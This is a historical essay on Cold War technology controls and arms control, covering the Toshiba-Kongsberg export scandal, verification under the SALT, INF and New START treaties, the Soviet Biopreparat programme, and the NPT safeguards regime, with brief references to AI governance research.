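The best-documented breach of CoCom's rules arose from the Soviet Union's effort to make its submarines quieter. John Walker, an American who sold US Navy secrets to the KGB, alerted the Soviet Union that American forces could track its submarines by the noise of their propellers. Quieter propellers need precisely shaped blades, so the Soviet Union looked to the West for machines that could cut them.

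In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Toshiba electronics group. Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four large nine-axis milling machines, each worth $4 million to $5 million. The trading arm of Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that guided them. The parties signed five contracts in 1981, and C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, handled the export.

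The sellers got their licences by falsely declaring that the machines had two axes, which CoCom allowed, and were going to a civilian site in Leningrad. Japan's trade ministry, which had sole charge of export licences, did not question the application, even though the model named on it was missing from Toshiba's sales brochures. Some of the equipment ended up in a naval shipyard near Leningrad. Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips over 18 months to install the machines, apparently without any Western intelligence agency noticing. In 1984 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four more milling machines, this time with five axes.

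Profit was an obvious motive, but Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet approaches. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it reconsidered when it learned that French firms were already selling the Soviets similar equipment in breach of the rules. The French government later defended those sales, saying that the machines were only slightly above the permitted limits and that CoCom "did not work very well". Once one supplier had broken the rules, the others could tell themselves that their own restraint achieved nothing.

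CoCom had no inspectors to discover this. Japanese officials said Wako Koeki's manager in Moscow revealed it in a letter to CoCom, while Pentagon officials said they had pieced it together from clues. The public learned of it from a Detroit newspaper in April 1987.

American estimates of the damage were alarming. One Pentagon official said the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over 15 to 20 years to recover its advantage. Senator Jesse Helms told Congress that the distance at which NATO could hear a Soviet submarine had fallen from 200 miles to 10. Other cost estimates were much lower, including one of $8 billion cited by Marks.

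These numbers came from officials and politicians in the middle of a scandal, and they probably overstate the machines' effect. The Soviet Union had also made advances in submarine design on its own. Wrubel notes that American officials first blamed the nine-axis machines, but later came to believe that the five-axis ones had made the submarine propellers. The sale was a serious breach, but nobody has shown how much of the quietening it caused.

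Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with hammers outside the Capitol in protest. A 1988 trade law banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for three years and barred both from American government contracts. It also barred Toshiba Machine's parent company, Toshiba, from government contracts, but let Toshiba keep selling its products in American shops.

Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. The Japanese government banned Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, raised the maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five, and promised to increase its export inspectors from 34 to 80. It also gave the trade ministry power to restrict exports for international security reasons. The National Academies note that the ministry's established authority had been to limit exports for economic reasons, although Japan had belonged to CoCom for decades.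 Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, charged its manager and proposed a new export law.

Galeev and Sastry consider this the only case of evasion that drew a strong American response. When smugglers diverted advanced VAX computers to the Soviet Union in 1983, for example, there was far less uproar. Galeev and Sastry suggest that American anxiety about Japanese competition partly explains the difference.

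The Toshiba scandal also took much of the momentum out of the campaign for looser controls, according to the Multinational Monitor (1987). Earlier in 1987, a National Academy of Sciences panel had encouraged the campaign by estimating that the controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year, a figure repeated in IATP's *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*.

### Growing lists and quarrelling allies

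Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom's history: control lists grow, restricted technology leaks out, and allies quarrel. The VPK's results and the Toshiba case are ample evidence of leaks.

Export control lists grow partly because a modern army depends on the whole economy behind it. In 1979 Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in trucks from the Kama River plant, which Western companies had helped to equip. Selling machinery to a truck factory had seemed harmless until then. Officials learned to refuse doubtful sales for fear of approving another one that would help the Soviet military. After the invasion the United States pressed its allies to restrict personal computers, including those in common commercial use. Mastanduno explains in the Texas National Security Review's podcast interview *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* that the concern was that the Soviets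 might link enough personal computers to get something close to the supercomputer they weren't allowed to buy. The allies replied that personal computers were already widely sold.

American presidents also used export controls to protest against Soviet conduct, such as the trial of a dissident, and State Department officials sometimes wanted to relax them in return for arms control. The allies had agreed to withhold military technology and saw no reason to use the controls for these other purposes. By the late 1980s the main American control list had 214 categories of goods, and only 124 matched CoCom's. If the United States refused to sell goods in the other 90, a European or Japanese competitor could take the order.

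The worst quarrel came after Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981. The Reagan administration imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union and extended them to foreign companies, including European firms working on a pipeline from there. European governments told their firms to ignore the American rules and fulfil their contracts. Even Margaret Thatcher, who was close to Reagan, complained that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". Lind and Mastanduno report that the embargo had virtually no effect on the Soviet Union. They consider the quarrel significant because conditions for cooperation were so good. CoCom's members belonged to alliances against the Soviet Union, and the whole Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, accounted for at most 10% of their trade.

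### Access or absorption

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union remained behind, even though so much technology got through, mainly because it could not absorb and spread what it obtained. Soviet factory managers earned rewards for meeting production quotas, and installing a new process put those quotas at risk. They also had no competitors to push them to change. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee had all tried to get the same IBM computer, often outbidding one another.

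The chemical industry is a useful comparison because Western firms openly sold it equipment. Hanson found that Soviet chemical plants went on depending on foreign suppliers rather than learning from these imports and catching up, which suggests that access was not the main obstacle. At one plant, the managers made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three turns anticlockwise.

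Supporters of CoCom can accept all this and still defend the embargo. Marks credits export controls with a critical role in winning the Cold War and points out that Russia around 1989 looked like America in the early 1950s. Central planning would explain that lag just as well, so the comparison doesn't settle whether export controls caused it. Marks also acknowledges that the Soviet Union had chosen to cut itself off from most Western trade, which made the embargo much easier to run.

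A better defence of the embargo focuses on weapons. Lind and Mastanduno concede that the Soviet military got priority for money, equipment and the best engineers, and that it was reasonably good at innovation. Poor absorption therefore explains the state of Soviet consumer goods better than it explains Soviet radars. In a 1983 estimate, released through the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, American intelligence agencies judged that Western technology had been a major factor in Soviet progress in microelectronics and computers since the early 1970s. If acquisitions helped the defence industry that much, delaying them by two or three years probably had military value, even if the controls stopped very little permanently.

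The defence industry's reliance on copying also strengthens the case for CoCom somewhat. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, argues that by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western production line, Western firms had moved on to something better. The white paper predicted that this problem would get worse, because copying newer chips would require tracing hundreds of thousands of connections and mastering each step of manufacture. Soviet ministries might have copied less if they could have bought complete, up-to-date chip plants with training and spare parts. Judging by the chemical industry, they would then have depended on further purchases, but they would have had more modern equipment in the meantime. CoCom probably kept Soviet military electronics some years behind where they would otherwise have been, while the planned economy prevented the Soviet Union from closing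 the gap by itself.

Lind and Mastanduno are less hostile to controls than their three lessons might suggest. In the podcast, Mastanduno says that controls are worth having if governments keep the lists short, though at best they make a "modest contribution" to staying ahead. Both doubt that the Soviet experience is a good guide to China, whose firms are far better at absorbing technology than Soviet firms were.

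### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Congress narrowed American export controls in 1988, in the same law that punished Toshiba. CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc collapsed, and its members dissolved it on 31 March 1994. Many of them kept its restrictions in force while they negotiated a replacement.

In 1996, 33 countries, including Russia, founded the Wassenaar Arrangement. It now has 42 members, who keep a common list of weapons and dual-use goods and exchange information about their sales. The members did not name a target country, and each government decides whether to approve its own exports, with no veto for the others. Most of the founders were thinking of countries such as Iran and North Korea, not another great power.

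The loss of the veto soon affected trade with China, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. American Machinist's *Wassenaar Failure* reports that in the mid to late 1990s the United States refused nearly half of the licence applications to export machine tools to China, while European governments approved almost all of theirs. The magazine writes for an industry that was losing those orders, but Cyril Bath lost its sale in 1976 in the same way. Russia's membership became a problem as its relations with the West worsened. Lind and Mastanduno report that Russia has obstructed updates to the control lists and used the exchange of information to gather intelligence.

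## US-Soviet limits on nuclear arms, 1963 to 2026

While CoCom's members were trying to keep Western technology from the Soviet Union, the United States was negotiating with it to limit the nuclear weapons both countries already had. They reached their first agreement in 1963, more than sixteen years after the Baruch Plan failed. The last one, New START, expired in February 2026.

| Agreement | In force | Main limits | How each side checked |
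|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | Since 1963 | No nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | Instruments outside the other's territory |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 to 1977 | Missile launchers frozen | Satellites |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 to 2002 | Missile defences at two sites per country, later one | Satellites |
| INF Treaty | 1988 to 2019 | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, data exchange, inspections until 2001 |
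| START I | 1994 to 2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Satellites, data exchange, inspections |
| New START | 2011 to 2026 | 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Satellites, data exchange, inspections |

### Why limits became possible

Talks on a test ban began in 1955 and kept failing over inspections. The United States and Britain wanted inspectors on Soviet territory, because instruments abroad could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union regarded such inspections as espionage. It argued for relying on equipment outside its borders, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), from an archive of American diplomatic history.

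In October 1962 the Soviet Union tried to station nuclear missiles in Cuba and came close to nuclear war with the United States. Test ban talks resumed in June 1963, and the parties signed a treaty on 5 August. Baker and colleagues cite the crisis as evidence that a severe enough threat can make rivals cooperate quickly. But the crisis did not persuade the Soviet government to admit inspectors. The negotiators avoided that dispute by leaving out most underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the treaty bans underground tests only if they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Underground testing then increased, according to EBSCO, so the ban reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development.

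Limits on the weapons themselves took longer. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. It also had fewer weapons, so a freeze would have kept it behind. American officials privately had doubts too, because Soviet inspectors might learn details of American warheads.

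Both obstacles had shrunk by the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969. The Soviet Union had built enough missiles to reach rough parity with the United States, and American satellites could now photograph Soviet missile sites well enough to count the silos.

### SALT I: limiting what satellites could count

The talks produced two agreements, signed on 26 May 1972. The Interim Agreement froze launchers for five years. A launcher is the silo or submarine tube that holds a missile. Satellites could see a silo, but they could not reliably count missiles in storage, so the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the numbers:

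| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

A country had to scrap an older launcher for each launch tube it added above its starting number. This kept the totals at 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union. The United States could accept the smaller total because it led in bombers, which the agreement did not cover, and in putting several warheads on one missile.

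Each side monitored the other with "national technical means", which are satellites and other instruments it could operate without the other's help. The treaty text, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, forbids interfering with them or deliberately hiding things from them. In effect, each government agreed to let the other spy on it from space. Either side could raise suspicions privately in a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission.

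The second agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, banned nationwide defences against missiles. According to the Department of State outline, it allowed each country two defended sites, one for its capital and one for a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site per country. The reasoning was that if one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more to get through. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the Nixon administration was also seeking an advantage for the United States.

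The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers but didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry. In the early 1970s both countries were developing missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that separate in flight and strike different targets. The agreement allowed both sides to add them when modernising their missiles, and satellite images couldn't show how many warheads were under a nose cone. The American Minuteman III carried three, so installing it in 550 silos gave the United States 1,650 warheads instead of the 550 it would have had with single-warhead missiles. The Soviet SS-18 carried up to ten, so the Soviet Union's 308 SS-18 silos could hold up to 3,080 warheads.

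MIRVs also made a first strike more tempting, because one missile could destroy several enemy missiles and all the warheads on them. When every missile carried one warhead, an attacker had to use at least one missile for each one it destroyed.

The difficulty of counting warheads only partly explains why SALT I did not limit MIRVs. In 1970 each side offered to restrict them on terms it could expect the other to refuse. The American offer required on-site inspection, and the Soviet offer included none. The United States was ahead in the technology and did not want to give it up. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later said he wished he had thought more carefully about the consequences of MIRVs.

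### The transparency-security trade-off

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a theory of why the superpowers limited only what they could monitor from a distance. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals would often be better off if both agreed to spend less. Fear of cheating can't fully explain why rivals seldom agree, because a country could prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect whatever it liked.

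Inspectors checking compliance with an arms agreement also learn other things about the inspected state, and the inspecting state may then prefer to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how it can rule out a deal. Country B promises not to build a new weapon, and country A monitors it. Compared with no deal, the agreement is worth 30 to B and 20 to A. A secret programme would subtract 2 from B's payoff and have a 20% chance of producing the weapon before A's next check. The finished weapon would leave B 100 better off than with no deal.

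If B cheats, it loses the 30 either when the weapon is finished or when A catches the unfinished programme. Let p be the chance that A catches an unfinished programme. B has no reason to cheat so long as

30 × (0.2 + 0.8p) ≥ 0.2 × 100 − 2

which requires p to be at least 50%. For its part, A will keep the deal only if exploiting what it learns would gain it no more than 20.

| Access for A | Chance of catching B | A's gain from exploiting the information, if B has few secrets nearby | The same, if B has many secrets nearby |
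|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Inspectors at one factory gate | 60% | 10 | 25 |
| Any site at any time | 95% | 40 | 80 |

If B has few secrets near the weapon, placing inspectors at the factory gate meets both requirements. If B has many, no level of access meets both, and the two countries keep arming even though both would prefer an agreement. Better satellites could still make an agreement possible. If they detected 50% of unfinished programmes, A would not need inspectors.

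The theory also implies that if monitoring revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was, because B could safely agree to as much inspection as A wanted. Gan notes that his model of an AI pause counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the harm to security, so a real pause could be harder to sustain than in his model.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods of rivalry that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Their evidence includes Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he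 was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of it. Limits on land and air forces would have needed inspectors, because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to military use. Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. It feared that if the French found out, they would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend them against Germany.

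Coe and Vaynman compare the failed freeze of 1964 with SALT I and conclude that satellites explain why only SALT I succeeded. Satellites were clearly important for verifying SALT I. But the Soviet Union had also caught up in missiles between the two negotiations, so the comparison can't show which change mattered more.

### Letting inspectors in

Satellites alone could not verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987, because the missiles it banned were small and crews could move their mobile launchers at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States therefore proposed inspections at any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials gradually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same right to enter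 American plants that worked on radar and stealth aircraft. Officials nicknamed the idea "Fruit Loops" because the Soviet Union could have demanded to inspect a cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether.

In the second round, the negotiators agreed to permanent monitoring at the gates of one missile plant in each country and inspections of declared sites. The Soviet plant made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed but which had the same first stage as the banned SS-20. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the missile's canister, so inspectors could tell the two missiles apart without seeing anything else. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the American government judged the risk acceptable.

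The agreement had other causes besides better equipment. Soviet political leaders had come to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide disorder and incompetence, and for a time Gorbachev proposed more intrusive inspections than the United States would accept. Coe and Vaynman interpret this as evidence that both sides had come to see the trade-off as mild. But a leader who wants an agreement for other reasons may persuade himself that inspections are harmless, and the evidence does not clearly show which explanation is right.

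The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their missiles and where they kept them. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, and inspectors from each country had checked that the other destroyed its missiles.

START I, signed in July 1991, applied similar methods to long-range weapons and closed the gap that SALT I had left. It assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, so counting the missiles also gave the number of warheads. Inspectors could examine individual missiles to check that they carried no more than the assigned number. The parties updated their data twice a year and shared measurements from missile flight tests.

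New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each missile and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, but the host country could cover the warheads to hide their design.

### How the parties found and answered breaches

Many suspected breaches of SALT I were ambiguous. In 1973 American intelligence found new silos at Soviet missile sites, although the agreement banned additional launchers. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists them among alleged Soviet infractions. The Soviet Union told the Standing Consultative Commission that the silos were underground control posts, and the United States accepted this after several years of watching.

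The Krasnoyarsk radar was a much clearer breach. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country and face outward, because a large radar further inland could help guide interceptors for a nationwide defence. In 1983 American satellites photographed one under construction deep inside Siberia. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking objects in space. The United States stayed in the treaty but refused to conclude a new strategic arms agreement while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and his government took it down without ever having put it into operation.

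The United States had less success with the INF Treaty. In 2014 it accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range, later identified as the 9M729. Routine inspections had ended in 2001, so the accusation depended on American intelligence, most of which stayed secret. American officials believed that the tests had begun as early as 2008. They later said that Russia had tested the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some kinds of missile, and over a shorter distance from a mobile one. Russia denied that the missile could fly more than 500 km and accused the United States of breaking the treaty too, including with missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. The United States withdrew in August 2019, also complaining that the treaty did not bind China.

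The radar was easier to deal with partly because of its size. It took years to build and was of no use until it was finished, so the United States had time to apply pressure. A cruise missile on a truck is easy to hide and can be ready for use while the evidence is still in dispute. The Soviet government of 1989 also wanted a new treaty, which the United States could withhold. By 2014 Russia had much less interest in pleasing the United States.

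### The sceptics' case

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that the rivals who most need arms control are too hostile to achieve it, and that countries friendly enough to agree have little need for it. On this view, treaties mostly ratify what governments would have done anyway. Trachtenberg (2025) applies the argument to the present in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He thinks meaningful agreements are impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its adversaries want to overturn it. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which also published Trachtenberg's article, adds that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

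SALT I gives the sceptics some support. The United States had stopped adding silos in 1967, so the freeze on them constrained it very little, and both countries put their effort into MIRVs instead. In 1991 Bush and Gorbachev each announced large cuts in short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty or inspections. The long delay over the 9M729 missile also fits the complaint about enforcement, although the Krasnoyarsk radar case does not.

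The INF Treaty is harder to dismiss as restraint that would have happened anyway. Both countries destroyed missiles they had recently built and deployed, and only four years earlier they had failed to agree on removing them. The interwar naval treaties also seem to have changed behaviour, since the powers spent less on large warships while other kinds of arming continued. The claim that states would have held back without a treaty also overlooks that each side may be willing to do so only if it can see the other doing the same, which a treaty with monitoring makes possible.

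Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control as part of a broader strategy for preventing war, which included containing challenges to their joint dominance. If so, counting the weapons that a treaty removed would miss much of its purpose. This view is plausible, but it makes success harder to measure, because many other things also helped to prevent a war.

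The sceptics are probably right that SALT I's limits on offensive weapons changed American plans very little. Their case is weaker for the INF Treaty. START I is harder to judge because the Cold War was ending when the parties signed it, and some of its cuts would have happened anyway. Even so, inspections let each country confirm cuts that it would otherwise have had to estimate from intelligence.

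### Since New START expired

Verification under New START broke down well before its limits expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, saying Russia couldn't let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine. Russia also stopped exchanging data but promised to respect the numerical limits.

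In 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump did not take up the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. He called it a "bad deal" and wanted a new one that included China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, said extending the treaty would not have helped the United States even if that had been legally possible. He objected that it did not cover Russia's tactical weapons or China's build-up.

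China refuses to join a treaty with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller. The United States and Russia have about 4,000 warheads each, while China has more than 600 and may reach 1,000 by 2030. Russia's condition for a wider treaty is that it also cover Britain and France.

The day after the treaty expired, Russia's government said that American and Russian negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi had agreed on the need to start new talks soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) also describes a report that they had discussed informally keeping to the treaty's limits for at least six months. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov replied that any extension would have to be formal. The two countries agreed to restore high-level military contact, which had been suspended since 2021.

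Little progress followed. In August a source told Kommersant that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). On 28 September Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. They repeated a 1985 declaration by Reagan and Gorbachev that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that they set no timetable and did not mention a treaty to reduce their arsenals. The 1985 declaration came two years before the INF Treaty, but the US and Soviet governments were already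 negotiating over specific weapons when they made it.

Without inspections or data exchanges, the United States and Russia are close to the position they were in under SALT I. Each can still count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but satellite images cannot show whether either country is adding warheads to its existing missiles, which no treaty now forbids.

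## Two treaties on dual-use technology: biological weapons and nuclear non-proliferation

Nuclear warheads have no everyday civilian use, so the American and Soviet governments could limit them without affecting hospitals or power stations. Two other treaties of the same period, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, dealt with technologies that civilian industry also needs. Nearly every country has joined both. The NPT, which provides for inspections, has a fairly good record. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, on a very large scale.

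### A ban by purpose

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it, on advice that such weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes the treaty as the first multilateral one to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and puts its membership at 189 states.

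The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins according to their purpose, because vaccine makers and hospital laboratories have to grow dangerous microbes. Article I, which NTI reprints, covers agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This wording remains useful because it also covers organisms that were unknown in 1972. But it can make one laboratory legal and another illegal when they have the same equipment and microbes and differ only in what their owners intend.

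The ban on delivery equipment raised the same problem. Switzerland reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment counted, because hardly any of it is specific to biological weapons. The United States objected that no state should decide this alone, and proposed judging each item by its design and intended use. According to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the International Committee of the Red Cross, few items would meet the American criteria.

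The treaty set up no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations, or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments knew about this weakness. They accepted it partly because they doubted that inspections of biological laboratories would work, and partly because they thought the weapons had so little military value that a country would gain little by cheating, even if it wasn't caught.

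### The Soviet programme

The Soviet leadership evidently saw more value in biological weapons. Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines but secretly worked on biological weapons. The armed forces also ran their own sites. By the 1980s the whole program employed tens of thousands of people.

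Outsiders got their first strong clue in April 1979, when an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. When the American government asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Several American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock. Nobody from abroad could visit the laboratory to check.

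The proof came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the network. The British and American governments confronted Gorbachev privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four of the sites. Soviet officials obstructed them and denied everything, but the experts left convinced that the sites far exceeded any civilian need. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Meselson's team then investigated in the city and showed in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

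Foreign governments therefore had no good evidence of the largest breach in the treaty's history until about 17 years after the signing. Russia promised in 1992 to open its sites but never let foreign inspectors into the main military laboratories, so no outsider has been able to confirm that all the work stopped.

The lack of verification misled the Soviet side as well. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoirs that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. He changed his mind after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991.

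### The collapse of the verification protocol

From 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would add verification to the treaty. The 2001 draft ran to about 210 pages. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected breaches. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations never resumed. American officials argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat but would expose biodefence work and the trade secrets of drug companies.

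In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The building that houses it may also contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons. He adds that ordinary politics, including a dispute over export controls, helped to defeat the protocol. Article III forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, while Article X promises them the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Western suppliers cited Article III when they restricted sales, and several developing countries cited Article X when they demanded an end to the restrictions.

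Iraq offers some evidence on whether inspections could have worked. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors in Iraq had far wider powers than the draft protocol would have given its inspectors. Iraq denied having made biological weapons until 1995, when inspectors confronted it with evidence that it had imported far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could use. So inspectors can uncover a biological programme, but in Iraq they needed four years and access that no great power would grant. The Americans were probably right that the protocol would have missed a small, well-hidden programme. But it would have had a better chance of detecting one the size of Biopreparat, and the United States did not propose a stronger inspection system in its place.

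### The nuclear bargain

Under the NPT, the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. All other members promised never to acquire any. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The two superpowers largely wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, and in August 1967 they submitted identical drafts. The Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, and the United States dropped a plan for a jointly manned NATO nuclear fleet that had been an obstacle to agreement. Gallagher and colleagues note that both superpowers wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to their own allies. They cooperated on the treaty while the CoCom embargo was in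 force against the Soviet Union.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, whereas the Baruch Plan had looked to the Soviet Union like an attempt to preserve American dominance. Mutual vulnerability probably helped, but the NPT was also much easier for the superpowers to sign because it did not require either of them to give up any weapons and left most of the sacrifices to other countries.

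Those countries had several reasons to accept. Vaynman and Volpe cite research showing that the superpowers coerced some of them, and that others held out for concessions. Inspections could also reassure a country's enemies. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their civilian nuclear industry. But they also recognised that the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack West Germany if inspectors could see that it was not building a bomb.

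### Safeguards and the suppliers' club

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), and civilian plants can produce both. The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore lets members make fissile material so long as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, can check that they use it peacefully. A senior American official argued in 1967 that without such checks the treaty would be ineffective in many countries, because intelligence agencies could often find a nuclear plant but usually could not tell what went on inside.

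The checks, known as safeguards, work like an audit. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and compare the results with the plant's records. Cameras and seals monitor the material between visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists environmental sampling and satellite imagery. The IAEA aims to detect missing material before a government could turn it into a bomb, which means within about a month for material that is almost ready to use and within a year for material that needs much more work.

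India's nuclear test in May 1974 showed that safeguards on treaty members were not enough. India had not joined the NPT, and its device used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, seven supplier countries began meeting in London and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The founders included the United States, the Soviet Union and also France, which had not joined the NPT at the time. They agreed on a list of items that they would export only under safeguards, and in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, the group added controls on dual-use equipment. It now has 48 members, including China.

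Nuclear non-proliferation combined arms control with technology denial. Some countries agreed by treaty to give up nuclear weapons and accept inspection. Suppliers denied technology to countries that stayed outside the treaty, and members that broke their promise could lose their imports too. Unlike CoCom, the Nuclear Suppliers Group included both superpowers, so a buyer refused by one bloc could not simply turn to the other.

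### The record

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Today there are nine. China tested its first bomb in 1964, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea is the only country that joined, left and built a bomb. South Africa made six bombs in secret, dismantled them and joined in 1991.

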